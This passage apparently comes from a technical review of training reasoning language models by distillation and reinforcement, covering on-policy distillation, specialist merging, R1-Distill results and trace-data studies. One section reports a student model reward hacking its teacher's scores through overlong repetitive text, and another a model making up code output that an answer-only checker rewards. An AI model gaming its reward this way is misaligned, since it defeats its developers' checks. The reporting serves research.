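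| There are 12 multiples of 8 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| The overlap is the multiples of 48 | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 |
| There are two of those | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| The answer is 26 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

Training now discourages the one wrong step. The wrong final answer gets a slightly positive score because it follows from the steps before it. The teacher grades each token based on the text so far and isn't given the correct answer, 24.

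### The difference from fine-tuning on teacher text

Fine-tuning on a teacher's text shows the student only how to continue from the teacher's own words. When the student makes a mistake the teacher wouldn't have made, it has to continue from a position it never saw in training. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces this concern to DAgger, an older method in which an expert corrects a learner in situations that the learner's own actions led to. In the worst case, small mistakes in ordinary imitation add up to a total error that grows with the square of the task's length.

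Suppose a student model has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each token of a 1,000-token response. On average, it will spend about 368 tokens off course if it can't recover from a mistake, but only one if it recovers immediately. On-policy distillation gives the student practice at recovering, if the teacher can continue well from a bad start.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Fine-tuning on teacher text minimises the forward KL divergence, from the teacher to the student. Suppose the teacher uses either of two good methods 49.5% of the time each and writes nonsense 1% of the time, and that the student can manage only one of two imperfect copies:

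| Student | Method A | Method B | Nonsense | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Sticks to one method | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours the student that covers both methods, even though it writes nonsense a third of the time, while reverse KL favours the student that sticks to one good method. Song and Zheng stress that the direction of the divergence and the source of the text are separate choices. For example, *Micius-Flash* (2026), which describes a lightweight model for engineering work, trains the student on its own text but uses forward KL. To save computation, it compares the teacher's 32 most likely tokens one by one and lumps the rest together.

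Scoring only the sampled tokens has a weakness too, because a negative score lowers the probability of a bad token without indicating what the student should have written. Song and Zheng explain that such an update raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. The token the teacher would choose therefore gains very little if the student almost never writes it. DeepSeek found that sampled scores were also noisy and often made training unstable, so for V4 it compares the full probability distributions over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

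### Merging specialists into one model

Developers in 2026 use on-policy distillation largely to solve a problem with reinforcement itself: training a model to be better at one thing can make it worse at another. It is easier to train a separate specialist for each kind of task, but users want a single model. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how the company makes one:

1. Pretraining produces a base model from at least 32 trillion tokens of text.
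2. For each field, such as mathematics, coding, tool use or following instructions, DeepSeek fine-tunes a copy of the base model on good examples from that field.
3. It trains each copy with GRPO, using rewards suited to the field. It also trains separate specialists for short and long reasoning, with different limits and penalties on length.
4. A single student learns from more than ten of these specialists by on-policy distillation.

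V4's immediate predecessor, V3.2, had a final stage of reinforcement on a mixture of tasks. DeepSeek replaced that stage entirely with distillation. The loss is a weighted sum over the $N$ specialists $\pi_{E_i}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

The formula contains no reward for correct answers, so reinforcement affects the student in this last stage only through the specialists' probabilities. In R1's pipeline, by contrast, another round of reinforcement followed the imitation.

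If every specialist graded every prompt, they could interfere with one another. With weights that add up to 1, the best student under this loss is a weighted geometric mean of the specialists:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_{E_i}(y\mid x)^{w_i}$$

If two equally weighted specialists give a response probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001, the geometric mean is below 0.01 before rescaling, so the low probability nearly rules out the response despite the high one. DeepSeek intends the student to follow the mathematics specialist on mathematics and the coding specialist on code, which avoids most such conflicts.

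*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes three similar stages for a model with 309 billion parameters. Xiaomi first fine-tuned the base model on millions of examples, with responses that its earlier specialist models had written. It then trained specialists by reinforcement in areas such as mathematics, coding, web search and safety. In the last stage, it sent each prompt to the teacher for that area. Unlike DeepSeek, Xiaomi by default adds an outcome score to the teacher's score, with a weight $\alpha$:

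$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\alpha A_{\text{outcome}}$$

Xiaomi compared the student with the best available teacher for each test:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (university-run contest) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
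| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

In mathematics and programming contests, a single student matched or slightly beat its reinforced teachers. The outcome score may explain why it could beat them, so these results don't show that distillation alone can produce a student better than its teachers. The student recovered less than a third of the gap on BrowseComp, where the best teacher was fine-tuned rather than reinforced. It got worse at creative writing, where the best teacher was its own earlier version, so the merge damaged an ability it already had.

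Xiaomi proposes repeating the cycle by putting the merged student through reinforcement again to produce stronger specialists. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* reports that the later MiMo-V2.5, which also handles images, finishes training with the same kind of merge, with a frozen copy of the student among the teachers to limit drift. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) names Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as two more systems that combine specialists in a similar way.

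On-policy distillation is also quick. *Learning to Foresee* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that it reached the same accuracy as reinforcement with smaller changes to the parameters. The researchers also recovered about 80% of the final reasoning performance by scaling up the changes from the first 10% of a run to the size of the final update. The comparison with reinforcement somewhat favors distillation, because distillation needs a teacher that has already been trained, often by reinforcement.

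### When the student collapses

Learning from a strong teacher model can severely degrade a student model whose writing differs too much from the teacher's. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared two teacher-student pairs on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. In the successful pair, other researchers had created the teacher by applying reinforcement learning to the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that served as the student. In the other pair, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B taught the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

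| Model | Accuracy | Responses cut off at the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related teacher | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Qwen3-4B rarely rambles, but the student trained on its scores rambled in almost every response. The loss fell smoothly in both cases, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed this. Cui and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B gave its best scores to the student's overlong, repetitive responses even before training. They call the collapse reward hacking, with the teacher's scores as the flawed reward. A plausible reason is that repetition is easy to predict. Once a text starts to repeat itself, a strong teacher may give the next repeated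 word a higher probability than the student does, so each repeated word earns a positive score.

Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, tracked a similar failure during training. They used a reinforced 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and a student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that had not been trained in long reasoning. Distillation made the student less likely to answer early. At points where it could either answer or keep reasoning, its probability of answering fell from 0.74 to 0.19 after 20 steps and to 0.07 after 100, overshooting the teacher's own probability of 0.30.

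After 20 steps, the student got the answer right 29% of the time when it kept reasoning, but after 100 steps it did so only 8% of the time. The teacher, continuing from the same points, was right 60% of the time. The advice to keep reasoning therefore harmed the student, which couldn't carry it out, even though it was sound for the teacher. As the student's text became incoherent, the teacher's probabilities spread over many tokens, and the student spent the rest of training learning to match them.

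A larger teacher isn't necessarily better, either. Hong and colleagues trained students of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that had been distilled from R1. Reinforced teachers of the same size produced large gains, while bigger models from the same family transferred little, despite higher benchmark scores. The reinforced teachers' strongest corrections tended to come at the start of sentences, which determine what the model does next. The bigger models' strongest corrections fell more often on technical details. At 7 billion parameters, the bigger teacher's corrections also cancelled each other out more.

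Both groups found that ordinary imitation helps prevent collapse. Hong and colleagues first fine-tuned weak students on their teachers' solutions. This barely improved accuracy by itself, but on-policy distillation then produced substantial gains. Cui and colleagues also had success with a similar warm-up, and with excluding responses that hit the length limit. On-policy distillation therefore needs a cold start much as reinforcement learning does, because both can train only on what the student writes.

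It may share another limit of reinforcement. In the successful runs by Cui and colleagues, the student became more reliable but solved no problem that its starting model couldn't. After extra sampling and a manual check, the starting model had solved 73 problems at least once, and the trained students had solved 65 and 63. Fine-tuning on teacher text can extend the range of problems a student solves, since the text may contain solutions the student would never have written. This fits the earlier finding by Yue and colleagues that a model distilled from R1's traces solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

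### Outside the training tasks

DeepSeek and Xiaomi merge specialists that grew from one base model, which should make collapse less likely. A merged model can still match its teachers on the tasks used for distillation and fall short elsewhere. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested this first with artificial arithmetic problems. They pretrained a small model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, made a teacher from it by reinforcement on 11 to 14 operations, and distilled the teacher into a fresh copy of the pretrained model. They measured the share of the teacher's improvement that reached the student:

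$$\text{share transferred}=\frac{s_{\text{student}}-s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{teacher}}-s_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $s$ is accuracy. The student acquired 93% to 96% of the improvement on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and 76% to 86% on problems with 15 to 17 operations, which neither model had trained on. Some of the teacher's ability to go beyond its training did not show up in its behaviour on the distillation problems, or not clearly enough for the student to learn it.

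With Qwen3-8B and real mathematics, students reached 97% of their reinforced teachers' scores on easier benchmarks. On harder contest problems, the students scored 8.6 points below the base model and the teachers 11.4 points below it, so distillation passed on some, but not all, of the damage from narrow reinforcement. A stronger outside teacher, Qwen3-32B, didn't prevent the loss when the training questions were all grade-school problems. Replacing 10% of those questions with more varied ones prevented it, and the student then beat the base model on all five benchmarks.

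Combining skills was harder. Wang and colleagues distilled one teacher's coding and another's handling of long documents into a single student, which improved at both. But its score on questions about long bodies of code, which need both skills, stayed at 44%, while the teachers scored 50% and 58%. Across three such combinations, students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher. The teachers were capable general models rather than narrow specialists, and a single model trained by reinforcement on the same mixtures did slightly worse overall. The weakness may therefore come from training skills separately rather than from distillation.

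Most of these experiments are small compared with V4, but a larger model may not remove the problem. In a preliminary trial with a 235-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues did not find that the loss on harder mathematics became minor. They reduced that loss in the 8-billion-parameter model by mixing in coding prompts that the original base model graded, which raised the student's AIME 2025 score by 6.7 points. Xiaomi's frozen copy of the student works on the same principle.

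Unlike a teacher, a verifier checks whether the answer is right. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a tiny model learned two arithmetic operations separately and then had to combine them. With distillation from imperfect teachers, accuracy rose quickly but stalled at 80% to 90%. With reinforcement on both operations together, after a short warm-up of supervised fine-tuning, accuracy rose more slowly but eventually surpassed that of distillation.

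## Distilling reasoning traces into smaller models

DeepSeek made Dev3 by fine-tuning V3-Base on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces generated by Dev2. It also fine-tuned six smaller models on the same examples and released them under the name R1-Distill. This training did not reward correct answers, so whatever the six models gained in reasoning came from imitation.

### The R1-Distill models

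According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek took open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and trained each for two to three passes through the data. With batches of 64, this took between 25,000 and 37,500 updates. DeepSeek expected that adding reinforcement learning would improve the models substantially, but left that to other researchers because it wanted to show what distillation could do.

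| Student | Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

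Even the smallest student beat two leading chat models of 2024 on the same AIME contest, where OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.3% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16.0%. It also had a higher Codeforces rating than either, but it did far worse than both on LiveCodeBench and on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Its GPQA Diamond score of 33.8% isn't much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

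The student's training before distillation also matters. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, which started from a model Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, beat the slightly larger Llama student by five points on AIME. It did not beat the Llama student on programming, and the two tied on science.

Dev3 is in effect a seventh student, with 671 billion parameters and the same training examples. It scored 78.1% on AIME and 71.2% on GPQA Diamond, beating the 32-billion-parameter student by only 5.5 points on the first but 9.1 on the second. The smaller model trailed Dev2, its main teacher, by 1.4 points on AIME and 8.6 on GPQA Diamond. The gaps are probably wider on GPQA Diamond because science questions depend more on facts, which a reasoning trace about a different question doesn't supply.

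*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of facts by extracting them from reasoning traces and adding them to the prompt. With these facts, instruction-tuned models could beat versions fine-tuned on reasoning traces by 10% or more. Facts from a fine-tuned model's traces also helped the original model, even when it already knew them. Fine-tuning on traces therefore seems to help a model recall what it knows, though a very small model may not have much to recall.

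### Distillation against reinforcement on one base model

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could do as well without a teacher. It applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B, the same base model it had used for its 32-billion-parameter student. The training questions covered mathematics, programming and science. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps, each with 16 responses to each of 32 questions, so the model learned from over five million graded responses.

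| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | AIME, most common of 64 answers | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Reinforcement learning brought the model about level with QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Alibaba reasoning model of the same size, which scored 50.0% on AIME. The distilled model scored higher than the one trained with reinforcement learning on every test. The gap was widest on the contest problems, at 25.6 points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench, and narrowest on MATH-500, where both models scored above 90%.

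DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, while small models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still fall short. Calling distillation economical leaves out the computation used to train the teacher. To get the 800,000 examples, DeepSeek first had to train R1-Zero, whose outputs became the cold-start data, and then run R1's first round of reinforcement learning. By DeepSeek's own figures, this took between 106,000 and 147,000 GPU hours, on top of pretraining V3-Base. DeepSeek could use the results for seven students, and a developer who downloads existing traces doesn't have to repeat any of that training. The comparison is therefore a good guide for someone who already has a strong teacher, but it doesn't show that imitation takes less computation to produce reasoning ability in the first place.

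The later DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero runs on the same base model showed that the reinforcement run could also have been stronger. But DAPO's 50% on AIME is still more than 22 points below the distilled model, so the weaker recipe explains only a small part of the gap.

### A comparison that favours reinforcement

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, got the opposite result. They gave both methods the same questions, roughly 8,000 of them. For distillation, a reinforced Qwen2.5-14B wrote one trace per question, and the student made a single pass through these traces. (The smallest student had a reinforced 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.) For reinforcement, the model attempted the questions itself under GRPO. The scores below are averages over GSM8K and two sets of competition problems, one of them MATH-500:

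| Qwen2.5 base model | Before | Distilled | Reinforced | Distilled, then reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| 1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| 3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| 7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | not tested |
| 32B | not given | 91.4 | 93.6 | not tested |

The 32B row isn't a controlled comparison like the others. It sets DeepSeek's distilled model against the DAPO model, which had different training questions.

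Reinforcement outperformed distillation at every size, though by only one point at 3 billion parameters. Javaheri and colleagues tried several ways to improve distillation. Keeping only traces with correct answers added less than a point for the 0.5B and 7B students, and so did using a smaller teacher for the 7B student. No variation made a distilled student better than its reinforced counterpart. But distillation raised pass@k more than reinforcement did when $k$ was large. That may be why distillation followed by reinforcement worked best, with distillation widening the range of problems the student could sometimes solve and reinforcement then making it solve them reliably.

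The one exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 84.7 after distillation and 79.3 after reinforcement. This base model often writes Python code and then makes up the output, since it can't run the code. The made-up output is often right, so a verifier that checks only the final answer can't discourage the habit, and reinforcement strengthened it. Distillation removed it by training the model to imitate a teacher whose traces contained no code.

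### Why the two comparisons disagree

The two experiments used very different kinds of distillation. DeepSeek trained its students on 100 times as many examples, repeated each one two or three times, and used a teacher with 671 billion parameters. Both groups distilled into Llama-3.1-8B. On MATH-500, it scored 24.2% after distillation by Javaheri and colleagues, 59.0% after their reinforcement, and 89.1% after DeepSeek's distillation. Here, which traces were used, and how many, mattered more than the choice between imitation and reinforcement.

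Trace length probably accounts for much of the rest. The mathematics examples in DeepSeek's dataset average 6,094 tokens. Javaheri and colleagues used a teacher with short traces and cut off every test response at 2,048 tokens. They found that a longer limit made no difference during reinforcement learning, but a student that has learned to reason for 6,000 tokens will often hit the 2,048-token limit before finishing. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 90.2% on MATH-500 in their test and 94.3% in DeepSeek's, which allowed long traces. The DAPO model scored 1.4 points higher than this student under the short limit, although the limit may have lowered the DAPO model's score too.

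When Javaheri and colleagues had Qwen3-14B, a strong reasoning model, teach the 7-billion-parameter student, the average score fell from 80.1 to 54.4. They suggest that students struggle to learn from much more capable teachers. That may be true, but the 2,048-token limit on answers could also explain the drop, since a student that copies long traces would do badly under that limit with any teacher that writes them.

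The tests also differ in difficulty. A base model solves GSM8K's grade-school problems often enough to give reinforcement many correct answers to reward. On AIME the base model rarely succeeds, and a teacher's traces contain solutions it would almost never have sampled. Settling the matter would require running both methods on the same hard questions, with long traces and a current reinforcement recipe. Until then, the safest reading is that reinforcement can beat a small amount of short-trace distillation on problems the base model can already sometimes solve, and that large-scale distillation from a strong reasoning model works better on hard ones.

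### Why traces can teach what solutions don't

DeepSeek criticized human solutions for leaving out reflection and checking, yet its student models learned to reason by imitation alone. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, give a mathematical account of how both can be true. In their account, the text a model imitates makes an exponential difference to how well it searches.

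They model reasoning as a walk through a maze. From the start, the model reaches a fork with $W$ branches, one of which ends at the target. Each branch is a chain of $K$ links. Within a link, $L$ parallel paths join the near end to the far end, and a single path leads on to the next link. The model picks each move based only on its previous move, and it can't tell which branch holds the target. At first it is equally likely to choose any path at its current position, including the one it just took.

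Suppose the model imitates perfect solutions, each of which goes straight to the target. It learns never to turn back while moving forwards. But the solutions contain no backward moves, so its behaviour on the way back from a dead end stays as it was. In each link it then has to do two things:

- cross back to the near end, which it does with probability $L/(L+1)$, because $L$ of the $L+1$ available paths lead there;
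- take the single path to the previous link, which it does with probability $1/(L+1)$.

If it fails at either, it is facing forwards again, and its training carries it all the way back to the same dead end. Its chance of leaving the branch in one attempt is therefore

$$\left(\frac{L}{(L+1)^2}\right)^K$$

With five parallel paths, this is one in 373 for three links and one in seven trillion for 15. Wei and Kim prove that the expected search time grows exponentially with branch length, roughly as $WL^K$.

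Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model trains on its own walks, which include dead ends. The reward is 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for each step, so the model gets a higher reward when it retreats quickly. It learns to keep going backwards once it starts to retreat, and its search time grows only as $WK$. In a simulation with 15 branches of 15 links and five parallel paths, it needed 900 steps on average.

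Wei and Kim then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the reinforced model's walks. This is ordinary imitation with the same loss as before, but the examples now contain wrong turns and efficient retreats. The student acquires the skill without receiving any reward, and its search time also grows as $WK$.

The theorem is about a very simple model and depends on favourable assumptions. Every walk continues until it reaches the target, so all walks are equally correct and the model learns only from the penalty on length. R1-Zero had no such penalty, and its responses grew longer during training. Wei and Kim expect, but don't prove, that a cap on length would work in place of the penalty, and R1-Zero did have a cap. The maze also has no equivalent of a question that the policy never solves, because even a random walk eventually finds the target.

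The theorem also doesn't show that imitation is weak in general. The first student fails because its examples never show how to back out of a dead end, and a person who wrote down their own dead ends could have supplied such examples. If an outside program stops the model from repeating a move, the search time after imitating perfect solutions falls to about $WKL$, which is no longer exponential. Reinforcement learning contributes an easy source of examples of recovering from mistakes, which are rare in textbooks.

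### How many traces a student needs

A student model needs far fewer than DeepSeek's 800,000 examples to start reasoning at length. In early 2025, researchers selected 1,000 questions with reasoning traces for difficulty, diversity and quality, named the set s1K, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on it to produce s1-32B. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) lists s1-32B at 50.0% on AIME 2024, up from 26.7% before fine-tuning, and at 56.6% on GPQA Diamond, up from 49.0%. By October 2026, the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cited several studies in which fewer than 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough to teach a model to reason this way.

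A small set may even be better than a large one if the student sees it often enough. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fixed the number of updates at 51,200, one trace per update, and varied how many different traces a base model saw. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA for Olmo3-7B. The last column gives the share of training tokens that the model's top prediction gets right:

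| Different traces | Passes | Average score | Training tokens predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2 | 75.7% |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5 | 92.2% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8 | 100% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4 | 100% |

The student that had memorised 400 traces scored 21 points higher than the one that had seen 51,200 traces once. Much of the gain came from learning to finish responses, since an unfinished response can't be right. After one pass, the model finished only 24% of its responses, even with 30,000 tokens available, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. This may be why Javaheri and colleagues found no benefit from extra passes over short traces, which a student can presumably learn to finish in fewer passes.

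Repeating traces works best when the number of updates is the main constraint. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), 2,500 traces seen eight times beat 20,000 seen once over the same number of steps, but 20,000 traces seen eight times, in larger batches, did better than both. More training helps only if the teacher is good. When Kopiczko and colleagues used traces from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, quadrupling the number of updates raised the student's best average score from 26.1 to 35.5. With a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher, the best score fell from 21.6 to 20.8.

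### Which parts of a trace matter

Whether a trace reaches the correct answer seems to matter surprisingly little. Kopiczko and colleagues sorted one teacher's traces by whether the final answer was right and trained a student on each set. After 16 passes over the data, the student trained on wrong traces scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 37.3% and 23.4% for the student trained on right ones. On AIME 2025, the student trained on right traces did better by less than a point. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong traces came from harder problems, where a good attempt is worth imitating even if it fails. Gandhi and colleagues had earlier found much the same in the arithmetic game Countdown.

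DeepSeek's filtering can still be useful. A wrong trace from a capable teacher may contain thousands of tokens of sound reasoning and a single mistake, so filtering by answer would matter more with a teacher whose wrong traces were mostly nonsense.

Students don't need every step either. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, cut a stretch from the middle of each trace, removing about 20% of all tokens, and compared the result with training on complete traces. These are averages over AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500:

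| Student | Complete | Beginning and end | Beginning only | End only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 1,000 traces | 73.5 | 75.2 | 73.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 100,000 traces | 65.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 100,000 traces | 59.0 | 60.0 | 58.2 | 52.7 |

Hwang and colleagues argue that the middle of a trace is largely redundant, and that a student model can fill it in from what it has already learned. To support this, they removed parts of a trace from a model's prompt without training the model. Its answers changed least when the missing part came from the middle.

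The gains from cutting are only one to two points, and the largest gain on AIME is little more than one question, so it's safer to conclude that cutting the middle does no harm. This need not conflict with Wei and Kim's theorem. Most detours and retreats occur in the middle of a trace, but the students were still trained on about 80% of the tokens, which leaves plenty of backtracking to learn from. A test of the theorem's main idea would remove every retreat and leave the rest of the trace alone.

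### Qwen3's small models

Alibaba made distillation the standard method for training its smaller models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes four stages of post-training for the largest models, including two rounds of reinforcement learning. Six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, did not go through these stages. Alibaba first trained them to imitate responses from larger models, both with and without reasoning, and then used on-policy distillation, with Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter flagship as the teacher.

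To justify this, Alibaba started from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already imitated the teachers' responses and compared two ways of continuing on mathematics and programming questions. Pass@64 is in brackets:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating teachers' responses | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
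| Then reinforcement | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation outperformed reinforcement learning on every test with a tenth of the computation. As in DeepSeek's comparison, that figure excludes training the teacher, which had itself undergone reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning run also started from a model already trained by imitation, so the experiment doesn't compare the two methods from a common base model.

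Alibaba takes the higher pass@64 as evidence that a teacher expands what the student can solve, while reinforcement doesn't. But the gain is one question in each contest, too little to overturn the finding by Cui and colleagues that successful on-policy distillation made students more reliable without enabling them to solve new problems. The efficiency gain is much harder to dismiss. Alibaba kept the method, and *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) credits it with cutting the cost and effort of building small models that also handle images.

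### What the student can't get from a teacher

A distilled student depends on outcome training already done on another model. DeepSeek's students could imitate efficient reasoning because R1-Zero had found some of it over 10,400 training steps, and Alibaba's could because the company had first trained larger models with reinforcement learning. In Wei and Kim's maze, too, the student learns to retreat only after another model has discovered how.

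Cetin and colleagues show that the teacher doesn't have to be large, or even able to solve the problems. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model each question together with its known solution and trained it by reinforcement to write an explanation connecting the two. Leaving aside terms that single out the worst token, the reward is

$$r=\text{avg}\,\log\pi_s(s\mid t,q)-\lambda\,\text{avg}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(t\mid s,q)\,\|\,\pi_s(t\mid q)\big)$$

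where $q$ is the question, $s$ the solution, $t$ the explanation, $\pi_\theta$ the teacher and $\pi_s$ a small student model. The first term is high when the explanation makes the solution seem likely to the student. The second is there to stop the teacher from simply repeating the solution. It penalises any step that the student wouldn't find plausible from the question and the explanation so far. Every explanation gets an informative score, so this training doesn't stall on hard questions as GRPO does when all 16 responses fail.

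A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 1,000 of these explanations scored 60.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 46.7% when trained on 1,000 cleaned-up traces from a much larger reasoning model. With 17,000 of each, the lead shrank to one question. A student can therefore far outperform the model that taught it, if it is already capable enough.

Distillation trains the smaller model on known solutions instead of having it search for its own, so it can't produce traces for problems that nobody has solved. The teacher also began with a short round of fine-tuning on existing reasoning traces. DeepSeek similarly concluded from its own experiment that distillation works well for passing on ability, but that going beyond what people can do may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

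## Whether the two kinds of training are different in principle

DeepSeek's pipeline makes it hard to separate copying from discovering. Dev3 learned only by imitating text, most of it written by Dev2, yet it scored higher than Dev2 on AIME because DeepSeek had first removed Dev2's wrong answers. Imitating a model's right answers looks much like rewarding the model for them, and the mathematics of the two is nearly the same.

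People who call imitation and reinforcement a dichotomy may be making any of three claims:

- The two have different learning rules, so they change a model's parameters in different ways.
- A finished model is the product of one or the other.
- What a model learns comes from different places, from an author in imitation and from checked attempts in reinforcement.

Finished reasoning models are trained by both imitation and outcomes. R1 went through pretraining and two rounds of fine-tuning, and even Microsoft AI's model, which copied no reasoning traces, was first trained on 30 trillion tokens of text. The two kinds of training can still be separated in principle, since AlphaZero learned Go without any human games.

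### The same gradient

Take a question $x$ that the policy answers correctly with probability $\rho$. With a reward $r$ of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, $\rho$ is also the expected reward. Because $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\rho=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

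Now sample $N$ responses, of which $N_+$ are correct. The wrong ones drop out of the estimate, which leaves

$$\widehat{\nabla_\theta\,\rho}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\text{correct}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)=\frac{N_+}{N}\left[\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i\,\text{correct}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the gradient for supervised fine-tuning on the correct responses. Reinforcement therefore moves the parameters in the same direction as fine-tuning, but the step is $N_+/N$ times as large. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves this for REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this type. One of the four earlier responses about multiples of 6 and 8 was correct, so REINFORCE would take a step a quarter the size of the one from fine-tuning on that response.

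GRPO also makes wrong responses less likely, but for a single question this doesn't change the average direction of the update. The average gradient is $\nabla\log\rho$ for correct responses and $\nabla\log(1-\rho)$ for wrong ones, where $\rho$ is the probability of a correct response. These gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so discouraging wrong responses moves the model in the same direction as encouraging correct ones, although any one batch may differ from the average.

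The two kinds of training match only on the first update, and only if the model wrote the samples itself. After that, imitation uses samples saved from an earlier version of the model, whereas reinforcement draws new ones from the current version.

### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built a training method on this connection almost three years before R1. The name stands for Self-Taught Reasoner. Their starting model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and the procedure was a loop:

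1. The model sees a few worked examples and writes reasoning and an answer for every training question.
2. Software discards the responses with wrong answers.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original pretrained model on the rest.
4. The new model answers the questions again, and the loop repeats until scores stop rising.

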